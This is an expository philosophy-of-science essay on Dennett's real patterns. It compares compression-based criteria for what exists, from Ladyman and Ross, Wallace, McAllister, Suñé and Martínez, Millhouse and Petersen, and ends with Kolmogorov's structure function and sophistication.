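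Depth could instead mean the time needed to produce the encoding itself. The instruction to repeat "0" a million times is only a few dozen bits long, so a computer can print the instruction almost at once. The zeros then pass, but only because the instruction is short. A fully compressed encoding has no regularity left to exploit, so the computer has to copy it out, and the time this takes depends on the encoding's length. On this reading, depth adds nothing to Kolmogorov complexity.

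The condition makes more sense if it is about how much computation a prediction takes. Recognising a glider, for example, saves an observer from applying the rule cell by cell. Ladyman seems to have this in mind when he writes that a fine-grained description of a system is possible in principle "but at a much greater computational cost". If so, predicting with the pattern should be compared with calculating from the microstate and the laws, rather than with the bit map. A bit map of the past contains no predictions, and one that included the future would make calculation unnecessary.

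Suñé and Martínez call logical depth a "relatively idiosyncratic choice" and trace it to Collier, who had argued for it as a measure of physical complexity. They replace it with Kolmogorov complexity. Let $C(D \mid P)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs the data $D$ when it can also use $P$ as an input. A library of speech statistics, for example, would shorten the program needed to reproduce a recorded conversation. The information that $P$ carries about $D$ is the number of bits saved:

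$$I(D:P) = C(D) - C(D \mid P)$$

In their version, $P$ is real if there is some dataset $D$ for which $I(D:P) > 0$ and no pattern $Q$ satisfies both

$$C(D \mid Q) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad C(Q) < C(P)$$

In other words, $P$ must shorten the description of $D$, and no simpler pattern may reproduce $D$ completely. This version is much clearer than the original, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the definition does not account for the saving in computing time that makes gliders useful.

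The formula also helps answer another of McAllister's objections. He thinks the non-redundancy condition allows at most one real pattern in any dataset, because the most economical pattern disqualifies all the others, and he sees no reason why the world should contain only one structure per dataset. But in this version a simpler pattern disqualifies another only if it reproduces all the data. A map of CpG islands falls far short of reproducing the whole genome, so it disqualifies no other pattern there. Suñé and Martínez make nearly the opposite complaint, that the condition still lets in redundant patterns.

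### Scale-relative existence

Rainforest realism makes existence relative to scale. According to IAI's *Coding the Universe*, tables do not exist at the scale of atoms or over geological time, and atoms do not exist at the scale of quarks. A physicist who studies quarks gains nothing by keeping track of tables. The regularities that make a table worth recognising hold only over certain distances and times, but the table does not vanish when somebody looks through a microscope.

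Ladyman distinguishes several kinds of scale, including length, time, energy, the number of parts and the number of interactions. A few particles in a huge volume are nothing like an ideal gas, even though they obey the same laws. The best laboratory vacuum contains more atoms and molecules per unit of volume than some of what astrophysicists call gases. Whether a region contains a gas therefore depends on the scale at which we describe it. Chemistry, too, no longer applies at temperatures high enough for electrons to escape from nuclei, because no compounds remain.

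This could make existence seem to depend on scientists' interests. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell counted any body as a material particle if its size makes no difference to the purpose of the investigation, so an astronomer can treat even a planet as one. Ladyman replies that although people choose the purposes, the world determines what works. Nobody can use classical mechanics to describe electrons, for example. He accepts that the boundaries are often vague. Geologists all agree about the major tectonic plates, but the total number depends on how they define a plate. Someone who tried to locate the edge of a plate to the millimetre would not understand geology.

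Ladyman and Ross also refuse to assume that there is a fundamental level, though they accept that one might exist. Physicists have not combined their two basic theories, the Standard Model of particles and general relativity. There is also no single way to order the levels. In particle physics, higher energies correspond to smaller distances, but in gravitational physics they do not. The series from ray optics through wave optics to quantum electrodynamics becomes more fundamental at each step, but it does not run from large objects to small ones. If every known object belongs to some limited range of scales, then having such a range does not distinguish tables from atoms. This is a reason to treat the two alike, but Ladyman and Ross still have to use their definition to show that either is real.

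### Wallace's criterion and the fluid in a box

Wallace also applies Dennett's idea to physics, but he uses it to relate one level of description to another. Under what he calls Dennett's Criterion, a large-scale object is a pattern, and it is real to the extent that theories that include it are useful, especially for explanation and reliable prediction.

His main example is again the sealed box, which could hold chlorine gas, water or molten iron. Instead of tracking every atom, physicists can describe the contents as a fluid, using a few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature at each point, and properties such as viscosity. The Navier–Stokes equation determines how the fluid changes.

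Some philosophers would accept both theories and deny that one is a better guide to what exists than the other. Wallace thinks this ignores what physicists have achieved. They can derive the Navier–Stokes equation from atomic dynamics. In many cases, most completely for dilute gases, they have also calculated properties such as viscosity, and the results match experiments. It would be very strange if the mathematics connected the two theories this closely but the things they describe were unrelated.

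Wallace therefore says that the fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of the atoms. The fluid can be continuous even though the atoms are not, because the pattern is best described as a continuum. A pattern also does not have to be an object made of smaller objects. Light is a travelling disturbance in the electromagnetic field, much as a glider is a travelling disturbance on the Life grid. Physicists treat the vibrations of a crystal as a gas of phonons, or units of sound, and each phonon is a pattern in the atoms' movements.

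Ladyman and Ross would agree that the fluid is real, but for a different reason. Wallace says they use real patterns to relate objects to phenomena within a single level, whereas he uses them to relate a higher level to a lower one. They can count the fluid as real because it compresses and predicts measurements of pressure and flow, even if nobody has derived its equations from atoms. They apply the same test to the atoms. Wallace's criterion cannot apply to a fundamental level, if there is one, because a fundamental object would have nothing lower to be a pattern in. Ladyman notes that in Wallace's earlier work on quantum mechanics, only higher-level things are real patterns, and the wavefunction beneath them is not.

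The difference matters most where a derivation is missing. Wallace says physicists will accept a new large-scale object if it is useful and belongs to a theory derived or constructed from a lower-level one. This standard suits fluids, but beliefs can't yet be accepted under it, because scientists have only fragments of the derivation. Rainforest realists can accept beliefs now, provided that they predict behaviour and do not conflict with physics. But rainforest realists have to explain what the patterns are patterns in, if not something at a lower level. Wallace can easily answer that question for fluids, and can also give a simple explanation of why fluid dynamics works.

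### The 2010 symposium

In the 2010 symposium *Protecting rainforest realism*, P. Kyle Stanford, Paul Humphreys and Katherine Hawley each raised objections to the book, and Ladyman and Ross replied.

Stanford argued that Ladyman and Ross needed one notion of structure to serve too many purposes. Structure had to take the place of objects in fundamental physics, survive when scientists replace one theory with another, and explain why theories sometimes correctly predict new kinds of phenomena. By structure they meant modal structure, the relations of necessity, possibility and probability among phenomena, which concern what would happen as well as what does. Stanford thought that saying a theory predicts successfully because it captures modal structure only restates that it predicts successfully.

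Stanford's historical example is the anatomist J. F. Meckel, who believed that embryos pass through the adult forms of more primitive animals and so predicted that human embryos would have gill slits. Biologists later confirmed the gill slits but rejected the theory completely, rather than keeping it as an approximation. Stanford also saw a dilemma. Ladyman and Ross hold that the patterns of biology cut across those of fundamental physics, so the structure that physics describes can hardly explain why biologists' predictions succeed. But if biology has to supply its own structure, cases like Meckel's suggest that the structure does not last.

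Ladyman and Ross replied that believing in modal structure affects research, because it gives scientists a reason to recover old laws as special cases of new ones. Einstein, for instance, kept the classical equation for gravity as a limit of general relativity. They denied that Meckel's theory described a structure at all. They called it an over-generalisation from a limited range of observations, and said that the structures relevant to biology are instead mathematical results about what kinds of information a process can transmit. They admitted that they lacked the space to answer the general worry about structure properly.

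The reply about Meckel is weak. If the regularities that biologists use do not count as structure, it is hard to see how structure supports realism about the objects of biology. Stanford quotes the geneticist T. H. Morgan, who rejected the old theory in 1916 but still accepted that the embryos of higher and lower animals resemble each other, and explained this by common descent. A more modest reply would be that this resemblance was a real pattern all along and Meckel explained it wrongly. That would save the pattern, though not the claim that successful theories get the deeper structure right.

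Humphreys objected to the special status that Ladyman and Ross gave fundamental physics. They held that scientists should reject any hypothesis in another science that conflicts with fundamental physics. They also held that a new metaphysical claim deserves attention only if it shows how two or more scientific hypotheses, at least one of them from fundamental physics, explain more together than separately. Humphreys pointed out that most of physics's successes in explaining other sciences come from non-fundamental physics, and that physicists can often study one range of scales while ignoring the details of smaller ones. He added that our knowledge that doxycycline treats Rocky Mountain spotted fever is much more secure than anything we know about quantum gravity.

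Ladyman and Ross answered that by "fundamental" they meant the part of physics that every measurement at every scale tests, and that they did not know which part this would be. They asked the reader to imagine a structure with no connection to the rest of physics. If no information about it could reach anyone elsewhere, it would be an idle conjecture. If information could reach them, fundamental physics would have to constrain whatever carried it. They did not expect physics to explain chairs or ticks. Their reply answers the charge that they wanted to reduce everything to physics, but it does less to show why every worthwhile metaphysical claim must involve fundamental physics, when so much of science makes no use of it.

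Humphreys also accused them of "intellectual evasion" for refusing to say what makes the structure of the world physical rather than mathematical. They replied that they would like to know, but saw no prospect of evidence for a clear boundary between the two. This is honest, but it leaves unclear what they are realists about.

Hawley's main purpose was to defend the kind of metaphysics that Ladyman and Ross had attacked, which proceeds largely by drawing careful distinctions. She argued that their own book would have benefited from such distinctions. For example, individuals seem to be real patterns in one place but only "epistemological book-keeping devices" in another. She also compared the book with a picture already familiar to metaphysicians, in which the basic facts concern which properties occur in which regions, and people call some regions "things" because they find them interesting,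 often for their thermodynamic stability. She asked how rainforest realism differed from this picture.

Ladyman and Ross conceded that her distinctions would have made the book easier to understand, even for themselves, and that their account of structure was incomplete. But they thought metaphysicians usually draw such distinctions without regard to science and then expect science to fit them. They did not answer her question about the familiar picture, although their definition contains an answer. Whether a pattern is real depends on whether it is projectible and whether any physically possible device could do without it, not on what people find interesting.

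A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews made a similar complaint about clarity. We normally describe a pattern of relations by mentioning the objects that stand in them. If relations are more fundamental than objects, it should be possible to describe them without mentioning objects, but the reviewer found almost nothing in the book about how to do so. The claim could simply mean that a complete description of the world needs no names for particular things, or it could be much more radical. In 2026 Ladyman wrote that many commentators had taken the claim to be about a fundamental level of reality, which he and Ross had not intended.

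### Ladyman's revisions in 2026

Ladyman's chapter keeps the central idea but relies less on the formal definition. A real pattern is now something that figures indispensably in projectible generalisations that predict and explain how the world behaves. Logical depth and bit maps are no longer mentioned. Ladyman admits that the idea applies so widely partly because it is vague, and he thinks each science can make it precise in its own way. He also partly concedes the point Humphreys had raised. He now sees a problem with the reference to fundamental physics in the rule for metaphysical claims, and suggests replacing it with "a more fundamental theory".

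He gives several reasons why the Game of Life is a misleading model of the world. Ladyman and Ross made some of these points in 2007, but he sets them out more fully in the chapter.

The grid has a known bottom level, made up of a finite number of cells that are either on or off. Physicists do not know whether the real world is like that. The cells also do not really interact, because the mechanism that changes them is hidden in the computer that runs the game. A glider keeps its form as its cells change, much as an animal keeps its form as its molecules change. But a glider does not exploit physical and chemical mechanisms to survive, as an animal does.

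In most of science, compression is also lossy, whereas Dennett's test and the theory behind it concern exact copies. The rule for gliders recovers the cells exactly wherever it applies. The gas laws use three quantities to describe a system with around $10^{23}$ degrees of freedom, and they recover its behaviour only approximately. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas at a fixed temperature, also fails if the volume changes too quickly.

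The most important difference is that a glider shows up in only one kind of data, the grid, while temperature shows up in many contexts. Ladyman calls this triangulation, a word he uses for two related ideas: that scientists should have several independent lines of evidence for a theory, and that a real object shows up in more than one way.

Atoms are his best example. Some scientists, including the mathematician Henri Poincaré, doubted their existence until the early twentieth century. Poincaré changed his mind because completely different methods gave matching values for the number of atoms in a given amount of matter. Geologists first proposed moving plates to explain rocks and fossils, and accepted them after studying magnetism on the ocean floor. Physicists concluded that cosmic rays were charged particles because the Earth's magnetic field affects their intensity, which would not happen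 if the rays were light.

Triangulation gives some protection against coincidences that a test on a single dataset might miss. The Titius–Bode rule compressed a list of planetary distances and made two good predictions, but no other kind of data supported it. It is less clear whether Ladyman means triangulation to be part of what makes something exist or only a standard for when scientists should believe in it. The plates are a difficulty for the first reading, because they were moving long before anyone measured the ocean floor. He could reply that they had always affected both the fossils and the magnetism, whether or not anyone had looked. That reply fits his second idea, but it assumes that we can already tell when two kinds of data concern one object. The page 233 definition gives no method for this, and the looser statement of 2026 leaves it to the judgement of the scientists in each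 field.

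## Whether the tests let in too many patterns

Anyone can split any dataset into any pattern plus a remainder, just as 7 can be written as 3 plus 4 or as 1,000 minus 993. The remainder is the difference between the data and the pattern at each point. A test for real patterns therefore needs to exclude most of these splits. McAllister thinks no test can do this, and that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

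### McAllister's argument

McAllister defines a pattern as an additive component of a dataset. If $E$ is a string of digits, any string $A$ of the same length is a pattern in it, because some remainder $R_A$ makes up the difference:

$$E(x) = A(x) + R_A(x)$$

He calls the remainder noise, but only in the sense that it is the part of the data nobody is currently studying.

His main example is the height of the sea surface around the world at one time. Oceanographers find several patterns in these measurements and attribute each to a different cause. The Earth's rotation makes the sea bulge into an ellipsoid, about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. Uneven masses in the crust and mantle add broad hills and valleys, so the sea around Iceland is about 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents, wind and differences in temperature and salt cause smaller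 variations. For example, the Pacific end of the Panama Canal is 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end. The finer patterns are more complicated than the ellipsoid but leave smaller errors.

The argument has six steps:

1. Scientists learn about structures in the world only through the patterns that those structures cause in data. A distinction between two structures is therefore idle unless it shows up as a difference between patterns. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, gave one explanation of the current when a magnet moves past a conductor and another when the conductor moves past the magnet. The measurements were the same, and in 1905 Einstein concluded that there was only one phenomenon.
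2. Every dataset contains every pattern of the right length, with some amount of noise.
3. Anyone who thinks that only some of these patterns correspond to structures needs a criterion that people can apply to the data. It must not presuppose which structures exist, and it must not depend on anyone's preferences.
4. Projectibility is not such a criterion.
5. Economy of description is not such a criterion either.
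6. Since no other criterion is available, all patterns have an equal claim to be real.

For the fourth step, suppose two patterns each fit a first dataset with 20 per cent noise. In a second dataset, the first pattern again has 20 per cent noise and the second has 35 per cent. Both are present in the new data, as every pattern is. We would normally say that only the first had held up, but McAllister thinks we have merely learned to revise our estimate of the second pattern's noise. To call the second unreal, we would have to treat 20 per cent as the boundary between what exists and what does not. He also imagines a final dataset that contains every observation ever made in science. The order of the observations cannot affect what exists, so in his view a record of successful predictions cannot settle which patterns are real.

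For the fifth step, he imagines an experiment in which a structure causes a pattern $P$. The data also contain a bogus pattern $Q$, which nothing causes, but $P$ gives the shorter description. The experimenter then keeps the structure but changes everything else that affects the measurements. With the right changes, $Q$ will give the shorter description. Economy of description then picks out the wrong pattern, even though the structure still causes $P$ and only the noise has changed.

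McAllister also argues directly for his conclusion. The world causes the whole of every dataset, he says, so some part of the world must cause each component, including whatever a particular project treats as noise. For example, astronomers who recorded the spectra of stars ignored the lines left by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used the same spectra to study how ozone levels varied during the twentieth century.

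He defended a stronger version in *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010). He held that distinct patterns are evidence for distinct structures, and that the world therefore shows all possible structures. In the 2026 chapter he still favours this view, but he calls it a hunch and leaves open whether one structure could cause many patterns.

### The cost of the remainder

The additive definition makes the word "pattern" trivial, because if every dataset contains every pattern of the right length, we learn nothing about a dataset by finding a particular pattern in it. Dennett's test depends on the length of descriptions, and a description has to include the remainder as well as the pattern.

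In the sea-surface example, suppose there are a million measurements, each to the nearest centimetre. A range of 20 kilometres contains two million possible values, so a bit map needs 21 bits per measurement. If the heights left after subtracting the ellipsoid span 200 metres, each measurement needs only 15 bits. Subtracting the ellipsoid therefore saves six million bits, and describing it might take a few hundred.

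An arbitrary pattern might be a table of a million heights drawn at random from the same 20-kilometre range. Almost no such table has a short description, so the table alone takes 21 bits per measurement, as many as the bit map. The remainders can lie anywhere from minus 20 to plus 20 kilometres, which takes another 22 bits each. The whole description is about twice as long as the bit map, so arbitrary patterns of this kind clearly fail Dennett's test.

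A pattern that is simple but irrelevant is harder to exclude. Using very few bits, someone could divide the oceans into a checkerboard and describe the sea as one kilometre higher on the black squares, then correct the error in the remainder. McAllister observes that subtracting a regular pattern from irregular data leaves a remainder about as complex as the data. This holds for the ellipsoid as well as the checkerboard, because the shortest program for the heights already uses the ellipsoid, whether or not anyone has subtracted it. A description could therefore start with the checkerboard, use the ellipsoid to compress the remainder, and still be shorter than the bit map, although it would be even shorter without the checkerboard.

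Dennett's wording leaves a gap. He requires only that some description of the data be shorter than the bit map. Meeting that requirement shows that the data have a pattern, but not which parts of the description make it shorter. A test for redundancy could fill the gap, so no one has to accept the checkerboard.

The argument about changing the noise is weaker than it looks. If the data were random, a fixed pattern $Q$ would save more than 20 bits in fewer than one dataset in a million, by the same counting argument that limits compression software. The experimenter has to choose the new influences with $Q$ in mind to make $Q$ useful, and then something does cause $Q$ in the new data. The noise argument does show that heavy noise can hide a real cause, as it hides bar code in Dennett's frame F, so a pattern that fails the test in one dataset may still pass it in another.

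The threshold for projectibility need not be arbitrary either, because it can be set at the accuracy of random guessing. Random guesses about the colour of a black or white dot are wrong half the time, so a pattern that is wrong 35 per cent of the time still helps, though less than one that is wrong 20 per cent of the time. An arbitrary string gives no predictions until somebody extends it, and an arbitrary extension will do no better than guessing. In the final dataset there would be nothing left to predict, but a short rule that fitted all the observations would still save an enormous number of bits, unlike an arbitrary pattern.

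The direct argument fails for a different reason. The world determines the sum, but it doesn't follow that some part of the world determines each term. If the sea at some place stands 40 metres above a reference level, anyone can write 40 as 1,000 minus 960, but nothing in the ocean has raised the water by 1,000 metres. By contrast, the Earth's rotation does raise the sea at the equator, and the bulge would be smaller if the Earth turned more slowly. McAllister anticipates the objection that there is no evidence of a cause for an arbitrary pattern, and replies that the pattern itself is the evidence. But on his definition the pattern would be present whatever the ocean was like, so it can't be evidence of anything in particular.

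In 2003 he had also claimed that empirical datasets are incompressible, which would mean that hardly any of them pass Dennett's test. Suñé and Martínez point out that such datasets can include photographs and sound recordings, which ordinary software compresses without loss.

McAllister accepts that his conclusion gives up the distinction between real and spurious patterns, and says that scientists choose which patterns to study for practical reasons, such as a preference for straight lines or for low noise. His argument shows only that a dataset can contain a great many patterns that save bits, many of them overlapping, and that neither of Dennett's criteria reduces them to a single list.

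### Patterns padded with noise

Ladyman and Ross added their non-redundancy condition to shorten the list. Suñé and Martínez show that the condition fails even in a simple artificial case. They take three random strings, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, each 200 megabytes long, and join them into a 600-megabyte string $A$. The dataset $D$ is two copies of $A$, one after the other. They also make a string $Q$, which is $A_1$ followed by 200 megabytes of new random digits unrelated to $D$.

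Given $A$, a program of about 54 bytes can print $D$, because it only has to print $A$ twice. Given $A_1$, a program still has to contain $A_2$ and $A_3$, so it needs about 400 megabytes, which saves 200 megabytes. Given $Q$, a program can discard the second half of $Q$ and then do the same as with $A_1$, so $Q$ also saves 200 megabytes. But $Q$ is redundant, because $A_1$ gives the same saving without the padding.

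The definition nevertheless counts $Q$ as real. In the version that Suñé and Martínez derive from Ladyman and Ross, a simpler pattern disqualifies $Q$ only if it reproduces the whole of $D$. That takes at least about 600 megabytes, and $Q$ is only 400, so no simpler pattern can do it. Any string that carries some information about a dataset and is simpler than the dataset counts as real. Adding noise to a real pattern can therefore produce another real pattern.

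An obvious repair would be to discard the longer of any two strings that both carry information about $D$. This gets rid of $Q$, but it would also discard $A_1$ in favour of the first half of $A_2$, although the two are about different parts of the data. The repair has to consider which information the strings carry as well as how much. Suñé and Martínez therefore call $Q$ dispensable for $D$ if there is another pattern $P$ such that

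$$C(D \mid P, Q) = C(D \mid P) \quad \text{and} \quad C(P) < C(Q)$$

The first condition means that once a program has $P$, adding $Q$ does not shorten it. The second means that $P$ is simpler than $Q$. A pattern is real if it carries information about some dataset and is not dispensable for that dataset. The results for $D$ follow.

| String | Complexity | Saving on $D$ | Ladyman and Ross's definition | Replacement |
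|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 600 MB | about 600 MB | Passes | Passes |
| $A_1$ | 200 MB | about 200 MB | Passes | Passes |
| $Q$ | 400 MB | about 200 MB | Passes | Fails, because of $A_1$ |

The replacement also rules out the checkerboard on the sea, because once a program has the ellipsoid, the checkerboard does not help it to print the heights.

The replacement excludes padded patterns, but it still admits overlapping ones. $A_1$ adds nothing for anyone who already has $A$, yet it passes because $A$ is more complex and so cannot disqualify it. The first half and the first quarter of $A_1$ pass for the same reason. Suñé and Martínez welcome the result for $A_1$, since researchers who had found only that part of the repetition would have learned something valuable about $D$. But their starting principle is that we should accept all and only the patterns required for a full reconstruction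 of the data, and a reconstruction that uses $A$ does not require $A_1$ as well.

There is also a limit on what a short pattern can save. Any program can include $P$ by using about $C(P)$ extra bits, so being given $P$ can never save much more than that. A law of nature that fits on one line therefore saves at most about one line, however much data it covers, while a long random string that happens to occur twice saves a lot. The law can still pass, since any saving is enough. But for very short patterns, the saving may be smaller than the constant that depends on the programming language.

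The definition also no longer requires a pattern to hold beyond the dataset, so a long run of sixes from a fair die would count as real if it occurred in somebody's records. And because a pattern needs only one suitable dataset, any random string becomes real if somebody writes it down twice. To address this, Suñé and Martínez restrict the definition to bona fide datasets, those from actual empirical research, though they leave open exactly what that includes. The restriction makes it harder to create patterns at will, but which patterns count as real now depends largely on which datasets are allowed.

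They could have avoided some of this by using Kolmogorov's structure function, which separates the regularity in a string from its noise, but they had a good reason not to, since geneticists study patterns that seem partly accidental. In about 10 per cent of the genome of the worm *C. elegans*, short runs of the letters A and T recur roughly every ten letters. The spacing may well be partly due to chance, but researchers care about the whole pattern because it appears to help keep inserted genes active in the worm's germline.

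### Models that do not compress their data

The argument so far has assumed that a good large-scale model is a compressed description of the data. Tyler Millhouse challenged this assumption in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021). On Dennett's view, a large-scale model succeeds because it compresses the details of a system's behavior, and so depends on a pattern in those details. Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work complicates this interpretation and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

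The literature he cites includes work on recognising faces and on finding cats' heads in photographs. One method of face recognition represents each photograph as a mixture of a few standard images. A computer can rebuild a rough copy of the photograph from the proportions of the mixture, so this is ordinary lossy compression. A cat detector, by contrast, only has to answer yes or no. It may be far smaller than the collection of photographs and right about almost every new one, but it predicts well without being a compressed version of the photographs, because nobody could use it to rebuild any of them.

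A defender of Dennett could reply that the detector compresses the labels. If the receiver already has the photographs, the sender can transmit the detector and a list of its mistakes instead of a label for every photograph. I think that is the right reply for the detector, but it changes the test from whether the pictures can be compressed to whether the labels can.

People supply the labels, and Dennett gives no rule for deciding whether a model has to compress the labels or the photographs.

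### Reading a pattern off a physical system

A model can also predict a system's behavior without showing how the system works inside. Two calculators can give the same answers even if one multiplies by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and a model of their inputs and outputs fits both equally well. In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse grants that data on running time might distinguish such methods, but objects that Dennett never explains how rich the data must be to support conclusions about what exists. Millhouse's own criterion requires a short interpretation program, which takes the system's physical states and outputs the corresponding states of the model.

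He had developed the idea for computers in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019). An interpretation consists of two functions. One maps the states of a physical system to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to actions someone could take on the system. The interpretation must also hold for counterfactuals. If the machine would have behaved differently with another input, the physical system would have to differ in the corresponding way. He chooses among rival interpretations by their simplicity.

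A rock that warms up in the sun shows why both requirements matter. It passes through a long series of temperatures, and someone could write a table that pairs each temperature with the next state of a chess program. The table needs an entry for every step, so it gets longer as the game goes on, and it contains all the information about the chess. The rock also wouldn't respond if the opponent made a different move. For a laptop, much of the matching between physical states and program states comes from a fixed rule about which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, however long the game lasts.

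According to a passage that Geometry Matters reproduces, interpretations tend to be simpler when the physical states that correspond to one state of the model resemble each other and differ from those for other states. The voltages in a laptop meet this condition. Millhouse told the Santa Fe Institute that the proposal is also a warning about scientific theorising, because people easily find reasons to keep a theory despite contrary evidence. Each exception added to explain a failure makes the interpretation longer, which counts against the pattern.

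The criterion excludes far-fetched patterns more effectively than Dennett's test, but applying it requires an accurate lower-level description of the system. It therefore cannot show that the entities of fundamental physics are real, and Millhouse says that fundamental models need separate treatment. It also makes it less certain that beliefs are real. Dennett could accept beliefs because they predict behaviour, but nobody has written a short program that computes a person's beliefs from the state of their brain. The criterion also makes reality a matter of degree and sets no length beyond which an interpretation is too long.

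### When parts compose a whole

Petersen (2018), in *Composition as pattern*, uses compression to answer the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's question of when several things together make up a further thing. Nihilists say they never do, so there are no tables. Universalists say they always do, so a cat and a table make up a further object, a cat-table. Van Inwagen's own answer is that things compose a whole only when their activity constitutes a life, which allows for the cat but not the table. Most people believe in the cat and the table but not in the cat-table, and Petersen wants a principle that agrees with them.

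His view, which he calls patternism, is roughly that things compose a whole when together they form a real pattern. He works with a simplified space of pixels, each of which has or lacks each of seven properties. This gives 128 combinations, which he draws as shades of grey, so a random region takes seven bits per pixel to describe. One region is a triangle of uniform shade, which takes hardly any bits. Another is a blob whose shades are random but come from only 32 of the 128, so it takes five bits per pixel. Both are compressible and stand out from the random background.

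Compressibility alone would let in far too many objects, because half of a uniform triangle is also compressible. Petersen therefore adds that the best compression of the whole scene must refer to the region. Two further conditions follow:

- **Maximality.** The same pattern must not extend to a larger region. A chunk inside a lump of clay is not a separate object, since the best compression describes the lump all at once.
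- **Minimality.** Every patterned part must help to compress the rest.

If $r$ is the whole region and $s$ is a patterned part of it, minimality requires that

$$C(r \setminus s) + C(s) > C(r)$$

where $r \setminus s$ is the region without that part.

The second condition excludes the cat-table. Suppose the cat is sitting on the table, and the best descriptions take 9,000 bits for the cat and 2,000 for the table. Knowing how the table is arranged does not help to describe the cat, so describing the two together takes about 11,000 bits and saves nothing. A routine for the pair would only call the cat's routine and then the table's. The same reasoning counts against "trout-turkeys". A pyramid of wooden blocks is different, because a program can describe one block and reuse the description for the others, so the pyramid is an object as well as the blocks.

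Maximality also helps with a puzzle from Peter Unger. Many particles at the surface of a lump of clay might or might not belong to it, so there seem to be a vast number of slightly different lumps in the same place. On Petersen's view, the clay minus a few surface particles is not another lump, because the same pattern includes those particles too.

Petersen recounts describing an early version of patternism to van Inwagen, who pushed two quarters together on a table and asked whether he had just made a new thing. Patternism implies that he had, because the description of one coin helps to describe the other. By the same reasoning, two similar cats curled up together would presumably compose a third object. Petersen replies that this is much easier to accept than van Inwagen's view, on which there are no quarters in the first place. He also suspects that we expect a new object to have a purpose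 or a history. His theory so far covers only connected regions at a single moment, so it leaves out objects with scattered parts and anything that depends on its history or function to be what it is, as many artefacts do.

Whether something is an object also depends on its surroundings. A ball of clay counts as an object when it lies by itself, but the same clay may not when it is part of a larger lump. If two patterns fit the same region, such as a lump and a sphere, Petersen leaves open whether the region contains two objects or one object with two properties.

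The most serious problem is the choice of programming language. Petersen notes that any finite string compresses to a single bit on a computer with that string built in, like Bennett's machine that stores the human genome, so anything could count as patterned. He recommends using a very small general-purpose computer as the standard, since it has little room for a stored string, and compares the choice to measuring velocity relative to the Earth. This works for cats and tables, which should be highly compressible on any small machine. But he also claims, as an advantage over van Inwagen, that patternism gives existence a sharp boundary, even if we cannot always find it. Whether a borderline case, such as an untidy heap of rather different blocks, counts as patterned could depend on which small machine we use, so the boundary is sharp only once we have chosen one.

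## Measures that separate structure from noise

Dennett, Ladyman and Ross, and Petersen all rely on some measure of how well a description compresses the data. The most familiar measure, the total length of the shortest description, does not separate pattern from noise. Random strings score highest, although they contain no pattern. A string of 10,000 bits that compresses to 5,000 might be an intricate text or 5,000 coin tosses followed by 5,000 zeros. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) notes that the difference between structural and random information mattered to Kolmogorov, who proposed a way to separate them in the 1970s.

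### Two-part codes

The description of Dennett's frame B already had two parts. The sender described bar code with 90 wrong dots, and then gave the number of the right set of dots. In general, the first part of a two-part code is a model, which is a finite set $S$ of strings that includes the string $x$. The second part is the position of $x$ in an ordered list of $S$. The total cost is

$$C(S) + \log_2 |S|$$

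where $C(S)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the set and $|S|$ is the number of strings in it. For frame B, $S$ contains every frame that differs from bar code in exactly 90 dots. The model takes a few dozen bits and the position about 420.

The same code fits the box of gas, with the pressure, volume and temperature as a short model and the position of the actual microstate as a very long remainder. Physicists usually assume that a gas in equilibrium spends equal time in all the microstates its conserved quantities allow. In Bédard and Bergeron's account, this amounts to assuming that the thermodynamic model leaves out only noise.

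Every string has two models that are no help. The set of all strings of the same length costs almost nothing to describe and leaves the whole string as remainder. The set that contains only $x$ leaves no remainder, but costs as much as $x$ itself. Kolmogorov's structure function covers everything in between. For each limit $\alpha$ on the length of the model, it gives the smallest remainder that any model within the limit can achieve:

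$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ C(S) \leq \alpha\}$$

Kolmogorov apparently presented it at a conference in Tallinn in 1973. The only first-hand record of what he said is a photograph of the definition on the blackboard, according to *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023).

The curve cannot go below $C(x) - \alpha$, because a two-part code is itself a description of $x$ and cannot be shorter than the shortest one. It also falls by at least one bit for every bit added to the model. Anyone can cut the list of $S$ in half and keep the half that contains $x$, which adds one bit to the model and takes one off the position. This teaches us nothing about $x$. A model that captures a regularity makes the curve fall faster. (All of this holds up to small errors that grow with the logarithm of the string's length.)

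The sophistication of $x$, a term that Moshe Koppel introduced in the late 1980s, is the length of the model at the point where the curve first reaches its lower limit. At that point, the two-part code is as short as any description of $x$, and the remainder cannot be compressed. Strings of zeros have very low sophistication, and so do random strings, because the best model for them is "all strings of this length". In an example from a survey that Semenov and colleagues quote, the model of the Mona Lisa would describe the painting "up to brush strokes".

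The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd arrived at nearly the same quantity and called it effective complexity. In *Effective Complexity* (2004), they describe it as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities. Their models are probability distributions rather than sets. Ay, Müller and Szkoła made the definition precise in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008). A distribution is good if $x$ is a typical outcome of it and the sum of its complexity and entropy is close to the smallest possible. The effective complexity of $x$ is the complexity of the simplest good distribution. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) reports that this differs from sophistication by no more than a logarithmic term.

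### A string made of blocks

Suppose a string of 10,000 bits consists of 100 blocks of 100 bits. For each block, a fair coin toss decided whether every bit in it had a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of being a one. At first, the models specify only how common ones are, either in the whole string or in each block.

Over the whole string about half the bits are ones, so a single figure for all of it saves nothing. Listing the types of the 100 blocks costs 100 bits. Once the type of its block is known, each bit carries only

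$$-0.1 \log_2 0.1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.469$$

bits of uncertainty, so the remainder is about 4,690 bits. The table leaves out the few dozen bits it takes to state the general rule.

| Model | Length of model | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 bits | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Strings that fit the list of block types | 100 | about 4,690 | about 4,790 |
| The string itself | about 4,790 | 0 | about 4,790 |

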